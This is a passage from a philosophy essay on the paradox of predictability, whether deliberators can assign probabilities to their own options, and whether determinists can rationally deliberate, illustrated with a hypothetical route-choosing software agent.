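Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers reached a similar conclusion in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010), which Takács summarises. They hold that the paradox arises only if the predictor is part of the universe, the system learns of the prediction, and the system responds by doing the opposite. A predictor outside the universe could calculate everything, including the failed predictions of predictors inside it, because its own prediction would not affect what happens.

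People do not always defy predictions about themselves. Alvin Goldman argued in *Actions, Predictions and Books of Life* (1968) that in some deterministic universes a person could read a complete and correct story of his own life, including his future, without making it false. Each entry he read in advance would have to describe something he would still do after reading it. Determinism doesn't guarantee that such a book is possible for a given reader, because that depends on how he responds to what he reads.

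### Which forecasts come true

A forecast disclosed to the routing agent is one more input. If the rest of the file and the message's arrival time stay the same, the agent is a function f that takes a forecast and returns a route. A forecast x is a fixed point if f(x) = x. With two possible forecasts and two possible routes, there are four such functions.

| Type of agent | Route if told "bridge" | Route if told "tunnel" | Forecasts that come true |
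|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the bridge | Bridge | Bridge | "Bridge" |
| Always takes the tunnel | Tunnel | Tunnel | "Tunnel" |
| Conforms | Bridge | Tunnel | Both |
| Rebels | Tunnel | Bridge | Neither |

The dispatcher can find out which type he has by running the copy once with each message. The copy must receive the message at the same stage of the calculation as the agent will. If the agent will receive it at 8:00:20, a third of the way through its 60 seconds, the copy must receive it 2 seconds into its 6-second run. The copy finishes its first run at 8:00:06 and two more, one for each message, end at 8:00:18, which leaves the dispatcher 2 seconds to spare.

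An agent might always take the tunnel because it never reads its messages, or because it reads the forecast, thinks about it and decides that the tolls matter more. Either way, "tunnel" is the only forecast that will come true, and the agent would be wrong to reject it. Such an agent is like the man who will not have beans, and MacKay's conclusion does not hold for it.

With a conforming agent, the dispatcher has two forecasts that would come true, and he can't choose between them based on the traffic and the tolls. He might as well pick the route he prefers. His forecast would be accurate, but by sending it he would be choosing the van's route. Ismael describes an extreme case of this, a machine that has to answer the question "What answer are you about to display?" Any answer it displays will be true, so it can display whichever one has the effects it prefers. She thinks decisions are also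 predictions that make themselves true, so the decider is free to make whichever one she likes. This is close to Velleman's view.

No forecast disclosed to a rebel will come true, but the dispatcher still knows exactly what the rebel will do. If he sends it the forecast "tunnel", he can write "bridge" on a slip of paper and be right, as long as he doesn't show the rebel the slip.

An agent can behave like a rebel without wanting to defy predictions. Suppose the dispatcher broadcasts his forecast of the agent's route to other drivers, who treat it as a recommendation and crowd onto that route. An agent that only wanted to avoid queues would then take the other route every time.

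If the van could also cross by ferry, there would be 3³ = 27 functions from forecasts to routes, and 2³ = 8 of them would have no fixed point, meaning that every forecast would fail. With n options, (n − 1)ⁿ of the nⁿ functions have no fixed point, and this share rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. Real programs are not functions picked at random, so this share does not estimate how often disclosed forecasts fail.

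### Forecasts that give a probability

The dispatcher might hope to do better by giving a probability instead of naming a route. Suppose he tells the agent that it will take the tunnel with probability p, and let g(p) be the actual probability that it takes the tunnel after seeing p. His forecast is right if g(p) = p.

If g is continuous (has no jumps), at least one such forecast exists. The difference g(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by continuity it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Suppose that the higher the forecast the agent hears, the less likely it is to do what was forecast, with g(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. If the dispatcher discloses 0.8, the actual probability is 0.4, and if he discloses 0.4, it is 0.6. But if he discloses 8/15, or about 0.53, the actual probability is also 8/15.

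The economist Herbert Simon used reasoning of this kind to argue that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even if voters react to it. Scriven objected that voters' reactions may change abruptly at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a published forecast, but will lose 5 percentage points if he is forecast to win. He will get 47% after any forecast above 50% and 52% after any other forecast, so no published forecast can be right. If he had started with 58%, the pollster could have published 53% and been right.

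A rebel's response has a jump in the same place. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a machine that predicts people's acts with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. One of its subjects, Bob, is a bit of a rebel. If someone predicts that he will do something with a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. In symbols,

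g(p) = 1 if p < 0.5, and g(p) = 0 if p ≥ 0.5.

Bob's choice is deterministic once he has seen the forecast p, so g(p) is always 0 or 1, and only a forecast of 0 or 1 could be exactly right. But g(0) = 1 and g(1) = 0, so both of those forecasts are wrong. The proof for continuous responses doesn't apply because g jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5.

If a deterministic agent's choice depends on p, the forecast probability that it will take the tunnel, then its actual probability of taking the tunnel must jump between 0 and 1 at some value of p. This jump does not always rule out a fixed point, which is a forecast that is still correct after the agent has seen it. For example, if an agent takes the tunnel whenever p is at least 0.5, forecasts of 0 and 1 are both correct. An agent has to randomise to respond gradually to p, which is why some designs for self-predicting agents allow it.

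Askell describes the puzzle as three assumptions that cannot all be true: one process always predicts correctly what any process will do, another always does something other than what it is told it will do, and someone can feed the first one's predictions to the second. People usually deny that a time traveller could kill his grandfather. It is much less plausible that Bob could not defy a prediction that someone else has shown him, so Askell is inclined to give up the first assumption.

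She suggests that we cannot always predict what agents like Bob will do, even with full information about them. She doubts that this should worry us much, since it happens when our predictions affect what we are trying to predict. That seems right, although "cannot predict" is a little too strong. The researchers can easily predict what Bob will do once he has seen the machine's prediction, as long as they don't tell him their own prediction.

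### Whether the paradox refutes determinism

Takács draws a much stronger conclusion, that the paradox refutes what she calls scientific determinism. In her example, a superintelligent computer called SIP9000 must predict whether a blue or a red bulb will be lit at noon. It records its prediction at 11:59 by pressing a blue or a red button. A simple circuit, the Negator, detects which button it has pressed and lights the bulb of the other color. SIP9000 will be wrong even if it knows every law of physics and has unlimited computing power.

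Takács defines scientific determinism as the thesis that every event could in principle be calculated exactly in advance, and she has in mind a predictor that is part of the physical world. The Negator is a good reason to reject that thesis, but not to reject determinism in the usual sense, which does not require predictability. The example even relies on the Negator working deterministically. If SIP9000 presses the blue button at 11:59, the red bulb will be lit at noon, and a technician who sees the button go down can predict this.

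Takács might reply that the same problem arises for the technician, who cannot hide a prediction about himself from himself. She argues that the paradox is essentially about self-prediction, where the predictor is also the subject. In her example, Peter uses a computer to calculate his own future decision and then reads the result. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes him and he may decide differently. She concludes that he cannot predict his own decision.

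However, a change in the brain does not always change the decision, as the example of the man who won't have beans shows. The prediction on the monitor can still come true if Peter would make the same decision whatever he read, or if he would go along with whatever he read. Takács's argument shows that no method of self-prediction works for every possible agent, but it leaves open whether some agents can predict themselves.

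She also draws on Victor Gijsbers, who argued in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2023) that the subject doesn't need to see the prediction. If it can carry out the same calculation as the predictor, it can work out the prediction for itself and do the opposite. Gijsbers derives this from Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. According to Takács, Rummens has replied that this is artificial mathematics with no bearing on physical agents.

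That reply seems too quick, since a computer, if it is an agent at all, is a physical agent of the relevant kind. But Gijsbers's subject still needs to know the prediction, even though the subject calculates it instead of reading it. Gijsbers concludes only that perfect knowledge of deterministic laws does not guarantee complete predictability. The dispatcher can still predict the route correctly if he keeps his copy's answer to himself and the agent cannot work it out before it has to choose.

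## Whether a deliberator can assign probabilities to her own options

A dispatcher can tell the routing agent that it will take the tunnel with probability 0.53. While it is still choosing, the agent might also estimate such a probability itself from its records of earlier mornings. People often seem to do this. A diner who usually drinks red wine but can't decide between red and white will say that she'll probably have the red.

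The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think such option-credences have no place in deliberation. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Ginet said only that the diner cannot *know* which wine she will choose, but Spohn and Levi object even to her thinking that she is 70% likely to choose the red.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a deliberator does not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of her options. The strong thesis is that she assigns them no probabilities at all. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), accepts the strong thesis but restates the weak one as the requirement that she treat every option as a serious possibility. A serious possibility can have a probability of zero, as does each point that a dart might hit on a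 board.

Levi applies the strong thesis only to the choice a person is making now. At noon the diner may think it 70% likely that she will order red wine at seven. She has to give up this credence when she starts deliberating at seven, although her companions can keep their own credences about what she will order.

### Betting on one's own choice

Many philosophers measure credences by bets. Suppose a bet pays 100 if it rains, and someone would be equally happy to buy or sell it for 45. Her *betting rate* for rain is the price divided by the payout, 45/100, so her credence in rain is 0.45. If the payout doubles, her fair price should double too, so the ratio stays the same.

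Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no such ratio for their own options. Suppose a woman can choose option A, worth 10 to her, or option B, worth 9. Someone offers her a bet on B that costs 2 and pays 2.5. Winning it would add 0.5 to the value of B, making it 9.5. A is still better, so she refuses. If the bet costs 8 and pays 10, the ratio is again 0.8, but B now yields 11, so she takes the bet and does B.

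| Price of bet on B | Payout | Ratio | Net gain | B with the bet | Her response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.5 | Refuses |
| 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 11 | Accepts |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | Refuses |
| 198 | 200 | 0.99 | 2 | 11 | Accepts |

She takes a bet on B if the net gain is more than 1, the amount by which A is better than B. That is why she turns down a bet at 0.1 and takes one at 0.99. If her bets revealed a credence in B, she would buy at low ratios and stop at some higher one. We therefore cannot infer from her willingness to bet how likely she thought she was to do B.

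Rabinowicz replies that this assumes she is certain to do B once she has bet on it. Suppose she isn't, and let q be her credence that she will do B after paying 8 for the bet that pays 10. If she does A after all, she is left with 10 − 8 = 2. Taking the bet is then worth

11q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 9q.

If she would get 10 by refusing the bet and doing A, she should accept it only if q is more than 8/9. For the bet that costs 198, q would have to be more than 198/199. So the price matters again as soon as she has any doubt, and what she should pay depends on her beliefs about what she will do.

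She could avoid such doubts by being certain that she would always choose rationally. But then, whenever she could work out which option was rational, she would be certain that she would take it, which the weak thesis rules out. On this reading, Spohn defends the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

Rabinowicz also constructs a better argument for Spohn's side. Offering an agent a large bet on B makes her more likely to do B, so the offer changes the credence it was supposed to measure. The dispatcher had the same difficulty with disclosed forecasts. But a bet offered today on what she will drink next week would also give her a new motive next week, and few people would conclude that she can have no credences about next week. One could remove that motive by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she makes it. This doesn't work for a choice she makes at the same moment as the bet,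 because she has no time to forget.

Rabinowicz concedes that a deliberator has no betting rates for her current options. He concludes that betting rates are a bad measure of credence in this case, so their absence doesn't show that she has no credences about those options.

Rabinowicz also describes a type of bet that would disturb the deliberator less. She agrees to trade a bet on B at a fixed price without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. Suppose her credence in B is 0.3 and the bet pays 10 if she does B. If the price is 4, buying is worth 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 to her and selling is worth 1. If she judges such offers by their worst case, she will refuse this one and accept only a price of 3, which is her credence multiplied by the payout. The agreement gives her no reason to do B or to avoid it, because she has no idea which side of the bet she will be on. Rabinowicz admits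 that people are almost never this ignorant about an offer, so it would be hard to measure anyone's credences this way.

### Levi's argument from feasibility

Levi has a further reason for the strong thesis. He thinks that if a person is certain she won't do something, it is no longer one of her options, even if she believes she has the power to do it. An option in his sense must be *feasible*, meaning compatible with everything she fully believes.

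Suppose again that A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, and that someone offers the woman a bet on A that costs 5 and pays 5. She now has four options:

- take the bet and do A, worth 10 + 5 − 5 = 10
- refuse the bet and do A, worth 10
- take the bet and do B, worth 9 − 5 = 4
- refuse the bet and do B, worth 9.

Taking the bet and doing A is as good as anything else she can do, and if the bet cost slightly less, doing both would be better than everything else. So she should be willing to pay up to 5 for a bet on A that pays 5, which makes her betting rate for A 1. If this is her credence, she is certain that she will do A, and B is no longer an option for her.

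The same reasoning removes every option that is worse than the best one. The remaining options are exactly those that the principles of rational choice would permit, so the principles never rule anything out. Levi thinks this would make them empty, because a person who uses them to police her own conduct must sometimes find that she could do something she shouldn't. He therefore gives up the assumption that she has credences about her options, since it led to this result.

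Rabinowicz objects that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them separately. For example, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, the woman should pay 5 for the bet only if she is certain that she will do A.

In his 2007 reply, Levi says this changes the example. In his version, taking the bet and doing A is a single option under her control, so if she chooses it she can't doubt that A will follow. If she instead considers the bet on its own and leaves it uncertain whether she will do A, she is treating A as something that might happen to her and is no longer deliberating about it, so there is no deliberation to crowd out prediction.

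Levi is right about his example, but the example makes the betting rate of 1 a strange measure of belief. If I bet a friend that I will stand up in the next minute, and then stand up, my willingness to bet shows that I was ready to make it true, not how likely I thought it was before he offered the bet. Levi himself says that a deliberator's betting rate for an option, if she has one, does not reveal how probable she thinks it is.

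Levi and Rabinowicz agree that bets don't measure option-credences, but Rabinowicz still accepts that a deliberator can have them. Levi replies that the purpose of a credence is to determine expected values, including those of bets, and that option-credences can't do this. He grants that a deliberator could have them without being incoherent, but says they would be a "useless epiphenomenon". This is a much weaker claim than that she cannot coherently have them, and it depends on whether option-credences have any use.

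### What option-credences could be used for

Spohn saw no point in saying that a deliberator assigns probabilities to her own options, because she chooses the option she likes best, however probable it is.

James Joyce accepts the first half of this. In a 2002 passage that Liu and Price (2019) quote in *Heart of DARCness*, he calls it absurd for a deliberator's view of whether an act is advisable to depend on how likely she is to do it. But he still thinks she can have a credence about what she will do.

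The arithmetic of expected utility shows why this credence doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the routing agent wants to know how likely the van is to be late if it takes the tunnel. The usual formula is

P(late | tunnel) = P(late and tunnel) / P(tunnel).

Suppose the agent's credence that it will take the tunnel is 0.2, and its credence that it will take the tunnel and be late is 0.05. Its credence that it will be late, given that it takes the tunnel, is then 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. If it later becomes more confident that it will take the tunnel, the first two credences might rise to 0.8 and 0.2, but the conditional credence is still 0.25. If arriving on time has a utility of 100 and arriving late has a utility of 20, the tunnel's expected utility is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 in both cases, because the agent's credence in taking the tunnel cancels out in the division.

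Rabinowicz has several replies to the charge that option-credences are useless. If they do no harm, it is unclear why a person should have to get rid of them. The diner's credence at noon was based on good evidence about her habits, and she still has that evidence at seven. Option-credences can also help her allocate her time, since she needn't think hard about an option that looks unattractive and she is unlikely to choose.

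Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) models deliberation using an agent's credences about what she will do. These start out reflecting how inclined she is towards each option. She calculates the expected utilities, then raises her credence in the options that look better and lowers it in the others. If her new credences are evidence about the world, she recalculates the expected utilities and adjusts again, until nothing changes. Suppose a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will wait for him in whichever city Death predicts he will visit. If Death's predictions are right 90% of the time and the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is p, his credence that Death will be there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. If p is 0.8, this is 0.74, so Damascus looks safer and he becomes less inclined towards Aleppo. If p falls below 0.5, Aleppo looks safer.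 The cities look equally dangerous only when p is 0.5, and if he adjusts gradually, p will settle at that value.

This man does not commit Joyce's fallacy. He reasons that he will probably go to Aleppo, so Death is probably there, so he should go to Damascus. His option-credence is useful as evidence about where Death is. This seems to me a good answer to Spohn, though it applies only when someone's choice is evidence about something else she cares about, which the diner's choice of wine presumably isn't.

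People can also have beliefs that commit them to an option-credence without their noticing. Suppose a human forecaster has sealed a forecast of the agent's route. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the forecast is right, whichever route it takes and whichever route the forecaster named. Let t be the agent's credence that it will take the tunnel, and f its credence that the forecaster named the tunnel. Then

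t = 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f)
f = 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t).

The only solution is t = f = 0.5. The agent's beliefs about the forecaster therefore imply an option-credence of exactly 0.5, even if it has never asked itself how likely it is to take the tunnel. (If the forecast comes from a copy that is always right, the equations reduce to t = f, and any credence will do.)

Levi accepts that if deliberation crowds out prediction, Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. In that problem, someone chooses between taking one box and taking two, and a reliable predictor has put a fortune in one of them only if he expected her to take that box alone. Levi argues that the calculations behind the dispute between rival decision theories require her to assign probabilities to her own options. But it is hard to see why she would stop facing a decision just because someone can predict her well.

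Option-credences also appear in game theory. When Robert Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players will reach a correlated equilibrium, he assumed that they start with the same probabilities for every combination of acts, including their own. Levi thinks his thesis casts doubt on this result. Rabinowicz thinks that most of game theory could manage without such assumptions, because a player usually needs to believe only that the *other* players are rational. But he doesn't know whether one can repair Aumann's argument.

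### Acts with a probability of zero

An option-credence cancels out of the expected utility only if it is greater than zero. If the agent's credence in taking the tunnel is one in a billion, and its credence in taking the tunnel and being late is a quarter of that, it can still divide one by the other and get 0.25. If it is certain that it won't take the tunnel, both credences are zero, and it has

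P(late | tunnel) = 0 / 0.

The quotient 0/0 has no value, because dividing 0 by 0 means finding the one number x for which x × 0 = 0, and every number satisfies that equation. The tunnel's expected utility is therefore undefined, and the agent can't rank the tunnel above or below the bridge. If a mistake has made the agent certain that it will take the bridge, it can't use this formula to discover that the tunnel would have been the better choice.

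Levi's version of the weak thesis doesn't prevent this. He allows an option to be a serious possibility even if its probability is zero, but the formula needs a positive probability.

Having no option-credence causes similar trouble, because the formula then has no denominator. Spohn noticed that this is a problem for evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by the probabilities of its consequences given that act. The strong thesis therefore threatens a standard method for deciding what to do.

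Rabinowicz suggests that the agent could have conditional probabilities without unconditional ones. It could believe that the van has a 25% chance of being late if it takes the tunnel, and have no view about how likely it is to take the tunnel. Alan Hájek, a critic of the strong thesis, has long argued that the usual formula doesn't define conditional probability. For instance, the probability of taking the tunnel given that one takes the tunnel should be 1, whatever the probability of taking it.

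People seem able to know what would follow from an option they are certain they won't take. A diner can be certain that she won't drink a glass of petrol and also know what would happen if she did. A program has such knowledge only if someone has given it a way to represent that knowledge. If the program calculates conditional probabilities by dividing by the probability it assigns to an option, its designers must either keep that probability above zero or tell the program what to do when it is zero. Designers of programs that search for proofs about their own output face a related problem, as do designers of agents that assign prior probabilities to their own policies.

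### Hájek's case for option-credences

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), thinks we should accept option-credences unless given a good reason not to, because a deliberator is uncertain about what she will do and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. He also argues that the strong thesis has odd consequences.

Bayesians, who treat rational belief as a matter of probabilities, usually say that a person should change her credences only when she gets new evidence. But if the strong thesis is true, the diner loses her credence about the wine when she starts to deliberate and regains it when she finishes, even though starting to deliberate isn't evidence about wine. She can also rank her options by how likely she is to choose them. Red wine is more likely than red wine followed by port, and both are more likely than petrol.

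If a deliberator can't assign probabilities to her own options, she also can't assign them to some things she isn't deliberating about. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that his wife will worry either.

In another example, a person studies someone's situation, habits and preferences and forms a credence about what that person will choose. She then discovers that she has been reading about herself. It would be odd if her credence disappeared at that moment. The routing agent could easily be in this position if someone showed it a log of its own past choices without saying whose they were.

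Hájek also answers several arguments for the strong thesis. Huw Price argued that, from her own point of view, an agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replies that she has plenty, including her past choices and perhaps a slight inclination, which nobody else can detect, towards one option. Jennie Louise discusses the argument that predicting one's own act means treating oneself as a mere object pushed around by outside causes. But the diner's friends can predict that she will order red wine without thinking that she is a mere object, and Hájek doesn't see why she can't do the same.

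Hájek's best reply, at least for agents with limited computing power, is to Levi. Even if a person is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know *which* option is rational. She deliberates to find out, and until she does, the worse options are still serious possibilities for her. Levi could say that an ideally rational agent would see the best option immediately. Hájek answers that such an agent wouldn't deliberate, so the thesis would have to be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

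For example, the routing agent may be certain at 8:00:00 that it will choose whichever route scores better, because it knows how its program works. But it needs 60 seconds to calculate the scores. Until then it could reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in each route, or 0.7 in the tunnel if the tunnel has won on 70% of similar mornings. Levi's argument doesn't rule out these credences, because it derives the agent's certainty that it will take the tunnel from its preference for the tunnel, and at 8:00:30 the agent hasn't yet worked out which route it prefers.

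Hájek thinks that option-credences have many theoretical uses, including in game theory and in models like Skyrms's. Price has since suggested that a deliberator may have option-credences that are *muted*, meaning that they don't guide her decision. Hájek points out that a muted credence is still a credence, so accepting muted credences means giving up the strong thesis.

### Resolutions that are hard to keep

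Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), agrees that Hájek has refuted many of the arguments for the strong thesis, but thinks he has missed the best version of the thesis, which she finds in Berislav Marušić's *Evidence and Agency* (2015). Choosing a wine is too easy to reveal the problem, because nothing is likely to stop the diner from ordering what she has chosen.

Suppose instead that Vavova is thinking of running a marathon, which requires months of training, and that she has kept 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. If she believes that she will keep this one, she goes against the evidence. If she believes that she probably won't, it's hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. It seems that she must be irrational, be insincere or never resolve to do anything difficult. The same applies to people who want to stop smoking or who promise to stay married for life.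 Vavova also has in mind women considering a career in philosophy, where women hold only an estimated 16.6% of full-time academic jobs.

In a second case, she would certainly do the training but has to win a place in the race by lottery, with a 30% chance of success. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But it is up to her whether she keeps training, while she can't decide to win the lottery. If she treats the two cases alike, she is mistaken about what she controls, and that mistake may cause her to fail.

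She concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but doesn't crowd it out. The 30% is still relevant to someone deciding whether to run, because it is evidence that training will be difficult and that she will need help. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may choose a method that is bound to fail. But the 30% doesn't settle whether she should run, and it doesn't mean the same to her as the odds of a lottery.

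Vavova is less sure how to express this in terms of credences. She suggests that the runner might believe her objective chance of success is 30% and yet be more than 30% confident that she will succeed, because success is up to her. But the runner's past resolutions were up to her too, and she broke 70% of them, so her freedom to keep this one doesn't distinguish it from those. She would need some other reason for confidence, such as a better training plan. Vavova also suggests that the evidence about the training is weaker than the evidence about the lottery, so the runner should be less sure that 30% is the right number. This is more plausible, but it would apply equally to the bookmaker.

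It may be simpler to leave the runner's credence at 30% and say that she uses it differently. Hieronymi's distinction between uncertain and impervious outcomes seems to be enough for this. Whatever the odds, the runner's decision to train can affect whether she trains but not the outcome of the lottery. Hájek could accept this, since it doesn't require the runner to lack a credence. He would still need to explain how she can sincerely resolve to do something she expects not to do, and his paper doesn't.

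### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price think many people in this debate are talking past each other. They compare deliberation to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning. For a few seconds the board shows no arrival time, and nobody finds this mysterious. Liu and Price call this a *benign updating gap*.

Liu and Price give the example of a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking about it. During the afternoon, it would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident, but she doesn't have a new number yet. One could say that she has no credence until she finishes, or that she still has the old one but has marked it as out of date. Liu and Price think it doesn't matter much which we say. If deliberation is also a kind of updating, the gaps in credence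 that worry Hájek are ordinary.

This answers Hájek's complaint that credences would vanish and return, but it doesn't yet show that deliberation is special. Liu and Price find what is special about it in Richard Moran's 2001 discussion of what philosophers call the *transparency* of a person's own thinking, which means that she normally answers a question about herself by considering a question about the world. If someone asks me whether I believe that it will rain, I normally answer by thinking about the weather and not by studying my own psychology. Similarly, if someone asks me what I'm going to do, I normally answer by considering what I have reason to do.

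In their example, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. They think the guest can answer the second question only by answering the first. The core of truth in the strong thesis is that a deliberator cannot, *as part of* deliberating about an act, base a credence about it on evidence about herself. They don't object to a credence that expresses how far her deliberation has got, like those in Joyce's model. They also don't object to her having a record of an earlier credence, or a phone that predicts what she will order. The phone isn't part of her, because it doesn't share the responsibility for her decision.

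I am not sure the toast example supports quite this much. A guest who is still making up his mind could say "probably, I usually do", and this answer would be intelligible and perhaps useful. Liu and Price could say that he has stopped deliberating for a moment to give it. But deliberation can take weeks, and it would be strange if a woman deciding whether to adopt a child lost her view about what she would probably do every time she thought about the reasons, and got it back whenever she stopped. It seems better to say, as Hieronymi does, that she can keep the view throughout.

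The strong thesis therefore fails if it means that a deliberator can't assign probabilities to her own options, or that she is irrational if she does. It also fails if it means that these probabilities are useless, since she can use them to predict where Death is waiting or how much help she will need with her training. The thesis survives only as a restriction on how she may use them. The probability that she will do something is not in itself a reason for her to do it, and she can't use it to settle whether to do it.

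A program can easily break this rule. Suppose that at 8:00:30 the routing agent has a credence of 0.7 that it will take the tunnel, based on earlier mornings. It can use this number to warn the tunnel's operators or to decide which route to examine first. But if it stopped comparing the routes and chose the tunnel because 0.7 is more than 0.5, it would choose the tunnel every morning from then on. Its forecasts would become more accurate even though they no longer depended on the traffic.

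## What a determinist must leave open in order to deliberate

A diner who thinks she will probably order red wine still regards white wine as something she could order. If she is a determinist, she also believes that the past and the laws of nature fix which wine she will order, so at most one of the two choices is metaphysically open. Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that these attitudes conflict. He thought that anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows that she believes she can do A and believes she can do B. He also thought that people can do only what they actually do if determinism is true, and that a determinist therefore contradicts herself whenever she deliberates. *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan, 1986) quotes his conclusion that anyone who rejects free will is condemned to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

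The opposing view is *deliberation-compatibilism*, which says that a person can rationally deliberate while believing that causes beyond her control determine her actions. It differs from the better-known view that people can have free will in a deterministic world. *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso 2020) defends deliberation-compatibilism, even though Caruso thinks determinism rules out the free will that people would need to deserve blame.

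Van Inwagen supported his claim with a thought experiment. A woman is in a room with two doors. She believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but she doesn't know which is which. She can deliberate about which handle to try, but it seems that she can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Van Inwagen explains this by saying that she doesn't believe, of each door, that she can leave by it. If he is right, a determinist is always in the same position, because she believes that all but one of her options are closed and doesn't know which one is open.

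### What the determinist believes

The contradiction is harder to find than it looks. A determinist believes that the past determines whatever she will do, but there may be no particular act that she believes it determines. Similarly, someone can believe that one ticket will win a raffle without believing that any particular ticket will win.

Ginet's thesis that nobody can decide what they already know they will do doesn't imply that a determinist who deliberates has contradictory beliefs. If a deliberator doesn't believe that she will order the red wine, she presumably doesn't believe that anything determines that she will order it. But Kapitan points out that she can lack this belief without believing that *nothing* determines it, and only the belief that nothing determines it would conflict with determinism.

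A determinist would contradict herself if she believed, of each option, that nothing in the past settles whether she will take it. Kapitan therefore thinks the dispute depends on what deliberators mean when they think they could do either of two things. He imagines a hiker at a fork in the path, whose companion asks whether he is aware of anything that will cause him to choose one path over the other. The hiker says he isn't, and that as far as he can tell the choice is entirely up to him. The words "as far as I can tell" suggest he means that either choice is possible given what he believes, not given everything that is true.

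Caruso offers himself as an example of a determinist who deliberates. One morning he decided what to wear after thinking about the weather, the people he might see and what looked best, and he believed in determinism the whole time. He says he is more certain of these facts than of any philosophical argument to the contrary. Van Inwagen could accept that Caruso deliberated but deny that he did so rationally, since van Inwagen's charge was that a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs. To answer this charge, deliberation-compatibilists have to say what a rational deliberator must believe and show that a determinist can consistently believe it.

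### Openness and efficacy

Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) describes a robot, the Mark 1 Deterministic Deliberator, which has interests and can deliberate when it has an opportunity. Dennett defines a real opportunity as a situation that the robot has information about and in which the outcome of its deliberation will be decisive. More than one alternative is then possible as far as the robot is concerned, even though it is deterministic.

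Cohen (2018), in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, suggests that "decisive" could mean that the agent would do whatever it came to believe it had most reason to do. He objects that rational deliberators needn't believe this about themselves. For example, a millionaire can deliberate about how much to give to charity while suspecting that she will give less than she thinks she should.

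Kapitan's condition is more exact. He thinks that an agent presumes an act to be open to him if and only if he presumes both of the following:

- He would do it if and only if he chose to do it.
- If S is any set of his beliefs, the act is contingent relative to S, meaning that S implies neither that he will do it nor that he won't.

Kapitan argues that an action isn't an option for an agent just because she knows she would do it if she chose to. In his example, Nadia is in an ice cream shop and knows that she would eat chocolate if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste, it gives her a rash, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Her beliefs therefore rule chocolate out, and she doesn't treat it as an option. She can still deliberate about the other 32 flavours. Kapitan thinks she could do so even if an astrologer convinced her that the stars had already ruled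 out one of them, as long as she didn't know which.

The room with two doors shows why ignorance is not enough either. Nothing the woman believes rules out her leaving by the left door, and nothing she believes rules out her leaving by the right. If deliberation required only that she be ignorant of the outcome, she could deliberate about which door to leave by. She can't, because she doubts that her choice would be effective. Consider these two statements:

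- If I choose to leave by the left door, I will leave by it.
- If I choose to leave by the right door, I will leave by it.

A determinist at a fork in the path believes that she will choose only one path and that the past fixes which one. She therefore believes that either "I will choose the left path" or "I will choose the right path" is false. She can still believe, of each path, that she would take it if she chose it, because the past fixing her choice doesn't make it false that she would have taken the other path if she had chosen it.

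Dana Nelkin (2004, 2011) holds that rational deliberators must believe that they have several alternatives and that their deliberation is the "explanatory nexus" among them. For example, a diner's deliberation should be able to explain why she ordered an appetiser rather than a salad. If the woman in the room leaves by the left door, the locks explain why she left by that door rather than the other, and her deliberation explains at most which handle she tried first.

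Derk Pereboom, in work published in 2008 and 2014, has separate conditions for openness and efficacy. In the 2014 wording that Caruso adopts, a person who rationally deliberates among several acts must satisfy both:

- The openness condition is that, for each act, she is not certain that she will do it and not certain that she won't. Her doing it must also be consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the context, or, if it is inconsistent with one of them, she must not believe that it is.
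- The efficacy condition is that, for each act, she believes that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would do it on the basis of that deliberation.

A proposition is *settled* for someone if she believes it and disregards any uncertainty she has about it, for instance while she deliberates.

If the routing agent has correct beliefs about its code and its file, one of its options isn't a serious possibility in Levi's sense, even before it has worked out which. If it also knows that its code and file determine its route, it fails Kapitan's test, because it knows that one set of its beliefs implies which route it will take. But it can pass Pereboom's openness condition, because it doesn't believe of *either* route that taking it would contradict what is settled. Pereboom's condition seems to give the right result, because the agent still has to compare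 the routes to find out which one its beliefs imply it will take.

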